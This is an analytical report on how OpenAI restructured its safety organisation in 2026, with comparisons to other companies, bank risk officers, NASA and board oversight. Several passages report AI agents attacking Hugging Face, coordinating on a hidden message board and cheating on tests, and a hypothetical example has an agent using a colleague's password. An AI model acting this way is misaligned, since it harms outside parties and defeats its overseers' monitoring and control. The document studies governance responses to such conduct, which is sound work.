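The changes in 2026 came in two steps. On 10 July news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face that same week, but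 the company didn't discover its part in the attack until 20 July, so this first step can't have been a response to the incident.

The second step came at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the disagreement. The outlet first published it without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's reply on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

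The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior people who each handle one subject, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro moved to studying what self-improving AI would mean. Nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether these people still form a team called Preparedness, and OpenAI's reply doesn't settle that because it doesn't identify the team's head, budget or members. If three leads report to Jain and nobody below Jain combines their work, it would be fair either to call the arrangement a team or to say that the team had gone.

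In April 2025, OpenAI described the work as divided by type of task, with teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. A team that runs evaluations sees every kind of danger, but a lead for biology sees only one, so under the 2026 division Jain or the Safety Advisory Group has to combine the leads' findings into an overall view.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He also said that the company's technical advances required stronger safeguards. The Next Web reported a second explanation, that OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public, and both may be true. One unnamed source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company wasn't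 focused enough, but a single source is weak evidence about a workforce of thousands.

OpenAI kept applying its Preparedness Framework. In August, about a week after the reported change, it decided that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and on 1 September it made Astra the first model it had rated at that level. The August decision is weak evidence of how the new structure works, because staff had presumably begun the tests under the old one. The September rating is better evidence that testing continued after the change.

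### Where the duties went

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lists the team's duties in detail. The table compares that list with the company's later documents: the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the August statement about subject leads, and the autumn posts on training, monitoring and outside assessors.

| Duty of the Preparedness team in 2023 | Who holds it in later documents | What became of it |
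|---|---|---|
| Test models and keep a scorecard of their risk levels | Leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Clear holders for three subjects |
| Check that the risk levels are in the right place | The Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each threat | Clear holder for approval |
| Collect recommended safeguards from other teams | Before training, the team that wants the run; before release, unnamed authors of a safeguards report | Moved partly to research |
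| Gather evidence from monitoring | Safety, security and research teams | Shared, and much larger than before |
| Coordinate outside audits | Four outside organisations do some of the checking | Checkers named, coordinator not |
| Maintain the framework | The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes | No named author |
| Forecast risks and give early warning | The Safety Advisory Group may recommend long-term investments | No named forecaster |
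| Look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed | "We" review the categories periodically | Nobody named |
| Send a monthly report on all risks to advisers, leadership and the board | Reports on individual models | No regular overview |
| Request an urgent review when a severe risk develops fast | "We" can request one; three teams respond to the most serious alarms | Clear for alarms, unclear otherwise |
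| Manage safety drills | Nobody; OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in 2025 | Largely dropped |

Companies reassigned most of the duties that concern one model or one subject, but left most of those that span every risk, or that prepare for something nobody has seen yet, unassigned. A company can divide testing by subject, but the search for risks that nobody has listed doesn't fall under any one subject.

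Some of the team's work grew after its duties were spread out. In 2023 the team mainly collected information on how customers misused models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with several automated layers, from detectors that read a model's internal activity to agents that investigate suspicious behaviour, followed by human responders. Outside checking has also grown. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors, which work inside the company with some access to non-public systems.

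Most of the gaps in the table predate the dispute. When OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a board committee, but none to a Preparedness team. It also removed the monthly report and changed "the Preparedness team can request a fast track" to "we can request a fast track". The rewrite came sixteen months before anyone reported that the team had disbanded, and it got far less attention. The team may have kept doing much of this work by custom, but duties that aren't written down are easy to lose when staff move.

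Three of the gaps became relevant in 2026.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level while OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework. In 2023, the Preparedness team had been responsible for maintaining it. The team had no publicly known head for most of the time when the update should have been written, though that doesn't prove the vacancy caused the delay.

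The same episode shows why forecasting was on the list. In OpenAI's hypothetical 2023 example of this duty, the team forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level for hacking within six months and asks for an urgent review. The forecast was supposed to give the company time to build strong security. In the real case, OpenAI's preparations were late. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August because the secure environments for them weren't ready, although somebody at the company may well have seen this coming.

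Drills were meant to build what OpenAI called "muscle memory" for emergencies, and the company planned at least one a year. In 2025 it shifted its focus to continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. That tests the software well, and the newer monitoring programme includes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. But drills test the step that was slow on 20 September 2026, when two and a half hours passed between a person looking at the alarm and the work stopping.

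The effect of the missing monthly report is harder to judge. Two groups at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board weeks before the leaders who handled the July incident knew about it. A regular report on every risk, also sent to the board of directors, might have brought the two sightings together. But the 2023 report was mainly about what models could do, so it might have left out an odd discovery on a test server.

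### Who owns loss of control as a whole?

OpenAI does not name anyone in its public documents as responsible for preventing loss of control. Its Frontier Governance Framework treats loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, but the section on responsibility doesn't assign an owner to any of them.

In 2023 OpenAI's first framework tracked loss-of-control risks under a single category, "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself, escape with its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve itself. The Preparedness team scored models on it. In April 2025 OpenAI split the category. Self-improvement remained among the tracked categories, for which the company tests every major model against fixed thresholds. Long periods of autonomous action and self-replication became "research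 categories", which get further study but have no thresholds. OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand these threats well enough. Its research categories also include two related topics, deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards.

The titles of the three leads named in August 2026 match the three tracked categories. None of their titles covers the research categories, which now include most of what people mean by loss of control. OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy, one of those research categories, was a model that carries out a cyberattack without human direction, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

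The gap is partly covered. The cybersecurity category requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, so the cybersecurity lead presumably works on some of this. Guidelines OpenAI published in September give each training run an owner, but the July incident developed over several weeks, in tests, and in front of different teams. If a regulator asked who owned the risk across all of them, OpenAI would probably name Jain. It may have an internal document that says so, but people outside the company can only guess.

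The Head of Preparedness would have been the other obvious candidate. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 as leading the technical strategy and execution of the whole Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI still listed the post separately from the head of safety systems, among seven people and bodies that may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. Two months later Scandinaro had moved, and the company didn't mention a successor in its August reply. The post could be vacant, merged into Jain's or held by someone OpenAI hasn't named.

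Losing a person whose whole job was the framework matters more than losing that person's right to propose changes, which six others have. Jain also has to run the safety organisation, which includes dealing with everyday problems in products used by more than a billion people. Those problems seem more urgent than a risk that may never materialise.

### Changes at other companies

Other developers have also reorganised their safety staff. The best-documented cases concern bias, privacy and harmful products more than loss of control, so they are useful mainly as evidence of how such changes affect an organisation.

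Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in two stages. The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them into product teams, leaving about seven, and in March 2023 the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest. A separate Office of Responsible AI continued to write the company's rules, but the team that had helped designers apply those rules to products was gone. The first stage looked like integration, but it left too few people to resist a cut five months later.

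Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. Meta said the move brought them closer to the technology, which is essentially the argument Brockman made in 2026.

Two changes at Google within a few weeks suggest that a reorganisation can create a clear owner for safety work as well as remove one. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new products against the company's AI principles, after the team's leader left. In February Google DeepMind brought existing and new safety researchers into one organisation for AI safety and alignment, under Anca Dragan.

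Anthropic offers the best contrast to the Preparedness post. In October 2024 its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, handed the role to Jared Kaplan. Anthropic announced the change, and the duties passed to Kaplan because the company's policy attaches them to the office. However, having the office did not prevent changes to the rule itself. In February 2026, while Kaplan held the post, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop dangerous training.

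Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for guardrails had publicly quit Anthropic and OpenAI within a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic the same month.

Departures alone are weak evidence that a company has stopped caring about safety. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, according to The Next Web, and several of them ran sales or operations. Researchers also have unusually good offers elsewhere. It matters more whether the company refilled the post, and with what powers. The wait of about ten months for a new head of preparedness is therefore more worrying than Candela's decision to go back to writing code.

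### What a company can lose and gain

A protected budget is probably the easiest thing to lose when a safety team is dissolved. OpenAI's 20% pledge was for Superalignment, an effort centred on one team, and when that team closed, no team was left to claim it. The company's newer spending on monitoring is more durable in one respect, because it grows with use of the monitored models and doesn't depend on any team's standing. But it funds the monitoring of today's models, whereas Superalignment was meant for open-ended research on how to control much stronger ones.

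Institutional memory is lost more slowly, and the loss is harder to notice. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised", and said it was also unclear who was working on it. When the company formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included five senior technical staff alongside board members. Less than a year later, only two of the five were still in the same or similar jobs. Written procedures can replace some of what such people know, but not the reasons behind a threshold or the near miss that led to a rule.

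A company can also lose someone with the standing to say no. One former senior employee said Mądry was at one point the only empowered person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI. This is one person's impression, and Mądry's power was informal, since OpenAI's published rules never gave the head of Preparedness a veto.

On paper, the head of safety has since gained more power than any head of Preparedness had, because the September 2026 guidelines let that person veto a training run. This is the strongest point in favour of OpenAI's new arrangement, but the reporting line weakens it. Since July the safety teams have reported to Glaese, who is also responsible for research, and the guidelines give another veto to the head or vice-president of research. A head of safety who objects to a run may therefore have to overrule their own manager, and a company should not rely on having hired someone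 willing to do that.

The other likely gain is speed. The Next Web argues that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", far from the engineers who could act on them. A cybersecurity lead who works beside the people building the test environments can get a flaw fixed the same day. Closeness didn't help on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. They had no rule that made stopping the default. OpenAI added one in August, and doing so didn't require moving staff between teams.

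When a safety team's work is divided by subject, the hardest thing to replace is an overall view of the risks. Hacking ability, long periods of autonomous work and a habit of cheating on tests might each look tolerable to the specialist who studies it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face combined all three. Someone has to be responsible for noticing such combinations. The Safety Advisory Group is an awkward choice because its members lead other parts of the company and review reports that others bring to them.

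### Questions to ask after a reorganisation

When a company dissolves or reorganises a safety team, it nearly always says that the work continues, and it is usually right about most of the work. Answers to narrower questions are more informative than this general assurance.

1. **Who owns loss of control across training, testing, internal use and release?** The answer should be one name. If it is a committee, the next question is who acts when the committee isn't meeting.
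2. **What can that person stop without asking anyone, and who sets their pay?** A right to advise is worth much less than a right to halt a run, and a right to halt a run is worth less if the person who wants the run writes the performance review.
3. **Where did each of the old team's written duties go?** The company should be able to produce a table like the one above, with the duties it dropped on purpose marked as dropped and a reason for each.
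4. **Who last wrote an assessment of all the severe risks together, and who read it?** A stack of reports on individual models is no substitute.
5. **How much computing power and how many full-time staff did the work have six months before the change, and how much does it have now?** Percentages need a stated total and period, as the Superalignment pledge showed.
6. **How many members of the old team still do the same work?** It is worth asking again after six months, because at Microsoft the second cut came five months after the first.
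7. **When did staff last rehearse stopping a model, and how long did it take?** The answer should include the time that people needed to decide.
8. **Which public documents still mention posts or teams that no longer exist?** In OpenAI's case, the first thing to check is whether anyone is Head of Preparedness.

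## Does a separate safety team work better than safety staff inside the development teams?

Evidence from banks and spaceflight suggests that neither arrangement works well alone. Safety staff who depend on the project they check tend to go along with it, and those who work far from the engineers rarely change the design. Their funding, rank and access to evidence seem to matter more than which team they belong to.

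### The case for embedding

When OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team among subject leads, Greg Brockman defended the change as a way to integrate safety more deeply with model development. A good argument for this is that much of a model's behaviour comes from training choices that look too small for a safety review, such as which tasks to include and what the automated scorer rewards. A safety researcher who worked every day on training the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have noticed the scorer rewarding a cheat and fixed it the same afternoon. A separate team would probably have received the finished model, measured the cheating and written a report, by which time a fix could take weeks of computing.

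Embedded staff are also harder to bypass. A team with a deadline can forget to invite an outside reviewer or send the documents too late for a proper review, but it can't easily do that to a colleague who writes part of the code. The Next Web notes that plenty of security organisations have moved their analysts in with the engineers for such reasons and called it an improvement.

The argument for placing safety staff inside development teams is stronger because few researchers understand frontier models well enough to test them. A company that puts those few in a separate department may leave its training teams with nobody who knows what to look for.

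### The case for separation

A safety researcher embedded in a development team usually reports to the manager responsible for the deadline. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) writes that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and that they may unintentionally play down worrying results because they want to release it quickly. The same pressure affects promises to pause, because a pause costs the company so much that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

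A separate team can also compare risks across projects, which a specialist inside one project lacks the time and access to do. And it gives someone the job of raising objections. In a team of twenty people who want to launch, anyone who raises a doubt may set the other nineteen back a week. Most people will do that once or twice, but someone whose job is to find faults can do it every month without seeming disloyal.

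The two arguments address different failures. Embedding safety staff in development teams helps when the people who could fix a problem don't know about it, and a separate team helps when they know about it but carry on anyway. OpenAI had both problems before the Hugging Face attack, when some leaders didn't know about the agents' message board and on-call staff who did know let the test continue.

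### How the three lines model divides the work

Banks and many other large companies try to get the benefits of both arrangements with the three lines model, which divides risk work between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and independent internal auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would do each job at an AI company. The table applies this scheme to a decision to let staff use a new agent model.

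| Line | General job | Who does it at an AI developer | Part in this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build and run the product, and manage its risks | Research leads, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer | Test the agent, limit what it can reach, own the residual risk |
| Second | Give expert help, monitor and challenge | A chief risk officer with risk, legal and compliance staff | Set the tests, examine the evidence, object if it is thin |
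| Third | Check independently that the other two do their jobs | Internal auditors, who report to the board | Check afterwards whether such approvals follow the rules and whether the rules work |

Suppose that 500 engineers are about to get an agent that can read private code and start training jobs.

1. The research lead's team tests the agent and finds that in 2 of 300 runs it used another employee's password to finish a task. The team adds a monitor to block this and asks for approval.
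2. The risk staff, who don't work for the research lead, read the transcripts. They notice that every test lasted under an hour, although engineers will leave the agent running all night, and they ask for longer tests.
3. The research lead objects that longer tests will take two weeks. The chief risk officer and the chief scientist can't agree, so the chief executive decides and has to record the reason.
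4. Three months later the internal auditors pick this approval and nine others at random. In four of the ten, they find that the monitor wasn't running on the tools the agents used most. They report this to the board without clearing the text with the chief executive.

The auditors have no vote on the launch, because they would then have to check their own decisions later. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit, as Schuett explains, tells it how far to trust that assessment. Directors need this second source inside the company because most of them work part-time and know mainly what executives choose to tell them.

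Most independent developers seem to lack an internal audit function. In 2022 Schuett found that large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society, and that smaller research labs usually had none. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still reported little evidence that anyone checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 let auditors see the safety case for a training run, but its public documents don't appear to describe a permanent audit department that reports directly to the board. If OpenAI goes public, it may well create one, since internal audit is standard at listed companies. But internal auditors have traditionally focused on finance, and a department that checked only the accounts would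 not address the risk of rogue agents.

It is also hard to decide who should challenge the developers. Schuett advises against giving this job to technical safety teams, who rarely think of themselves as managing risk. That advice is difficult to follow because a legal or compliance department usually can't judge whether a test for deception was any good. Technical safety staff will therefore have to do much of the challenging, and the company has to make sure that the people who trained a safeguard don't also grade it.

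The three lines model is much more popular than the evidence for it warrants. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest was a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units did. This survey measured perceptions, and its small group of respondents had a professional interest in the answer. Critics also argue that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge, and that risk staff may not realise they see only what the developers show them.

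### What internal auditors could check

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit, which require different amounts of specialist knowledge. A model audit checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's actual behavior. It requires scarce specialists, and its results go out of date quickly. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary computer auditors can do much of this work, and the controls change more slowly than the models. A governance audit checks who can approve, escalate or override a decision, and is the cheapest of the three.

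This division partly answers the objection that hardly anyone knows both AI and auditing, which Schuett lists among the main limits of the idea. An auditor could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack by comparing a list of everything the agents ran on with a list of everything the monitors covered. The auditor would have needed persistence and the right to see both lists, but not much knowledge of machine learning.

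It is harder for audits to keep pace with model releases. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would span about three releases. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better, but they would take more time from the safety staff whose work is being audited. Giving more people access to code and logs also increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixed team, with a permanent internal head who can see the most sensitive material and outside specialists who see less of it.

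Internal audit also slows releases and can lose its independence. OpenAI spent six months checking GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors could have delayed the release by further weeks or months if they had found flaws in that work. Executives have a strong incentive to prevent such delays, and at other companies they often influence auditors informally. Auditors who can report directly to the board are better protected only if they are willing to do so.

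### What happened at banks with powerful risk officers

Banking has the best data on whether strong risk staff make a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used annual reports and shareholder documents to build an index based on whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

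The study then compared each bank's score with its risk in the following year, from 2000 to 2008. The main measure was tail risk, meaning how badly a bank's shares did on the worst 5% of days for the stock market. A rise of one standard deviation in the score, a fairly typical difference, went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored well in 2006 also held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans. The Journal of Finance version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covered a longer period, 1995 to 2010, and also found lower tail risk at banks with higher scores.

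The difference is large, but the risk officer may not have caused it. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks, and used older data to allow for past risk influencing the choice of controls. The result held. But a new chief executive could still hire a strong risk officer and cut risk for the same underlying reason, and these methods probably can't fully rule that out. An AI developer that copied the job title but was not itself cautious might therefore gain very little.

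The index measures how senior and well paid the top risk officer was, and how well information about risk could reach the board. It doesn't measure whether the risk staff worked among the traders or separately. The study therefore supports giving safety staff standing, which a company could do whether they work in a separate team or inside the development teams.

The bank study applies only loosely to AI. Investors judge a bank every day through its share price, but nobody has a daily measure of how close a developer is to losing control of a model. A bad loan also hurts the bank that made it, whereas much of the harm from an escaped AI model may fall on people outside the company. Risk officers could therefore protect their own company well and still leave everyone else exposed. There are also too few AI companies to repeat the study on them.

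### Why NASA's safety staff could not stop a flight

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. NASA had safety offices at its headquarters and at its human spaceflight centres. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find them deeply involved at every level, but it found that safety staff were "largely silent" in the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam.

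NASA's shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres' safety offices and decided how much to buy, so it was paying the people who judged its work. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the programme, the centre and headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The safety offices couldn't carry out detailed analysis themselves, so they could only approve what the engineers gave them or argue in committee against people who nearly always knew more.

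Managers also wrongly put the burden of proof on the engineers assessing the damage. The engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a NASA safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety work still depended on the agency's programmes for money, so for most practical purposes the safety organisation wasn't independent. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, describes a safety programme that kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors.

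The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

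The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is probably the most useful part for an AI developer. Foam had hit earlier shuttles that landed safely, so NASA's managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement about the message board in June. In both cases, the people who decided whether the event mattered also wanted the work to continue.

### The evidence for integration

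The same investigation gives some of the best evidence for keeping safety close to engineering. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for separating system safety from mainstream engineering, where it was too weak to influence the shuttle's design. One of the board's models was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. The Navy made the engineers who owned the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate office, but those engineers didn't answer to the managers who controlled cost and schedule.

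The Navy's safety engineers were integrated with the technical work but independent of the deadline, which removes much of the apparent conflict between the two sides. Brockman's argument is mostly about keeping safety staff close to the work, and the case against it is mostly about deadlines, so a company could in principle accept both arguments.

NASA later moved further towards integration. It first gave the new technical authority to a scattered network of designated people, then moved the role into its existing engineering organisations. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the changes made it safer, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

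The Board's other comparisons need similar caution. Launches involving the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the rockets, budgets and customers presumably differed too. The Board also chose its examples because they had good records, so it may have missed organisations with the same structure and worse records.

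Like NASA, AI developers build experimental machines under pressure to keep a schedule. The Navy can write down what a safe reactor requires, but AI researchers can't yet do that for a model, so an independent authority at an AI company would spend much of its time working out those requirements. It would also need the same few specialists that the training teams want.

### What matters more than the team's place on the chart

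A developer could copy the Navy by putting safety researchers in every training team but having a head of safety outside the research department hire, pay and promote them. A small central group would combine their findings, and internal auditors would check the arrangement. Whether this worked would depend on more than the formal structure.

An AI company's safety budget has to include computing power. A safety team that must ask the research department for chip time is in much the same position as NASA's safety offices were. The team needs an allocation that the research department can't cut halfway through a project and that is large enough to rerun important tests, not just read the results.

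Access to evidence matters at least as much. The AI equivalent of the missing photographs is a full set of transcripts, including those of failed runs, and the right to test the model without asking its developers. A summary by the team that wants approval is a poor substitute. The Board found that NASA's information lost detail at each step up the hierarchy. In one slide for managers, the fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data appeared near the bottom.

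The head of safety should report to someone who isn't responsible for the research schedule. Where that isn't the case, as at OpenAI, having internal auditors report separately to the board would partly make up for it.

Pay and careers are harder to protect. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in under three years. A long fixed term makes it harder to remove someone for an unwelcome decision, although in a young field it could also keep the wrong person in place. Bonuses for safety staff shouldn't depend on a launch. Shares are also a problem, because a safety officer who owns part of a company that is about to go public will gain from a successful launch just as other shareholders will.

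Finally, safety staff need a way to raise concerns above their own managers. Engineers at two NASA centres emailed their concerns about the foam, but the emails never reached the managers running the mission. The Navy's reactor programme encourages minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees, its managers must examine the decision critically themselves. A developer could let any safety researcher take an objection to the head of safety and then to the board, and require a written answer before the work continues.

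Few companies will provide all of this at once. Access to evidence and a protected budget should probably come first, because a safety officer who can't examine the model has little basis for deciding when to use a veto.

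## What can a board of directors do about loss-of-control risk?

A board of directors is normally the only body inside a company that can overrule the chief executive. If safety staff object to a model and the chief executive disagrees, their only appeal within the company is to the board. But boards don't run training or read monitoring alerts, and most directors have other jobs. They hold a few broad powers, most of which work better before an incident than during one.

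A board can set the level of risk the company accepts before anyone knows which model it will affect. It might decide in March that no model may work unsupervised on training code until the monitors catch 95 of 100 planted attempts to switch them off. Executives would find that rule much harder to agree to in June, with a model ready and a competitor's already on sale. At OpenAI, the chief executive, not the board, accepts the residual risk of a particular model. OpenAI presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", rather than for a vote, to a committee of its nonprofit's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which holds the oversight role for EU purposes.

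The board also appoints the chief executive and can remove them, which is its strongest power and the hardest to use over a single model. It can demand information, including raw transcripts, and speak privately with safety staff. It can delay or stop a release if the company's rules give it that right. It can also commission an outside review and receive the results before management edits them. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack excluded the company's own response, which a board would most need an outsider to examine.

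### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more explicit power over AI models than any other board committee in the industry. OpenAI created it in May 2024, weeks after the Superalignment team ended (TechCentral, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the directors who first led it (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

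Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Only Kolter was a machine learning researcher. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until the committee's concerns were addressed.

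These arrangements were OpenAI's own and it could have changed them at will. They became harder to change in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the main ones:

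- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair doesn't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.
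- The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

California's agreement also requires senior company executives to be available to the attorney general's staff every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. These terms make it much more binding than a promise in a blog post. But the Foundation's control over appointments depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up.

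The agreements leave two questions about the committee's power open, and both matter for loss of control.

It is unclear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. Under California's text, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release needs its consent. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, likewise says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. In the Preparedness Framework, however, leadership decides and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". A committee too busy or uninformed to act would block a launch if its consent is required, but would let it through if it only has a right to intervene. A document from 15 September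 2024 might settle this, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain asked for it in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training or internal use. The agreements let it require safeguards up to halting a release. They also give it oversight of model development, so a lawyer could argue that its approval right covers training too. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a committee whose clearest power is over releases might have had no occasion to consider it.

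### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The committee had four members in the autumn of 2025, according to UNB, so Christiano was probably the fifth, and the second with a research background in machine learning. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He keeps an advisory post in government but takes no part there in any model evaluations or in matters involving OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

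In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce loss-of-control risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. New directors rarely write this about their company's main risk, and he has the technical background to notice when a briefing leaves something out. But he has only one vote, and OpenAI hasn't published the committee's rules for making decisions.

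Christiano's appointment may also have helped OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors by October 2026 who don't sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. California requires one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. California's attorney general may well accept him anyway, since a new director with no history on the company's board is arguably more independent.

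### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

The committee is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of any model. It reviewed the safety tests of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI delayed several things in 2026, but its posts on the two-week training pause and on Astra don't mention the committee. The public knows more about what OpenAI told the White House, because an official there told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

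On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI therefore held the model back because of how it behaves rather than what it could help criminals do. The decision also suggests that safety staff can persuade a company to delay a model without the board's help, although the committee may have been involved privately.

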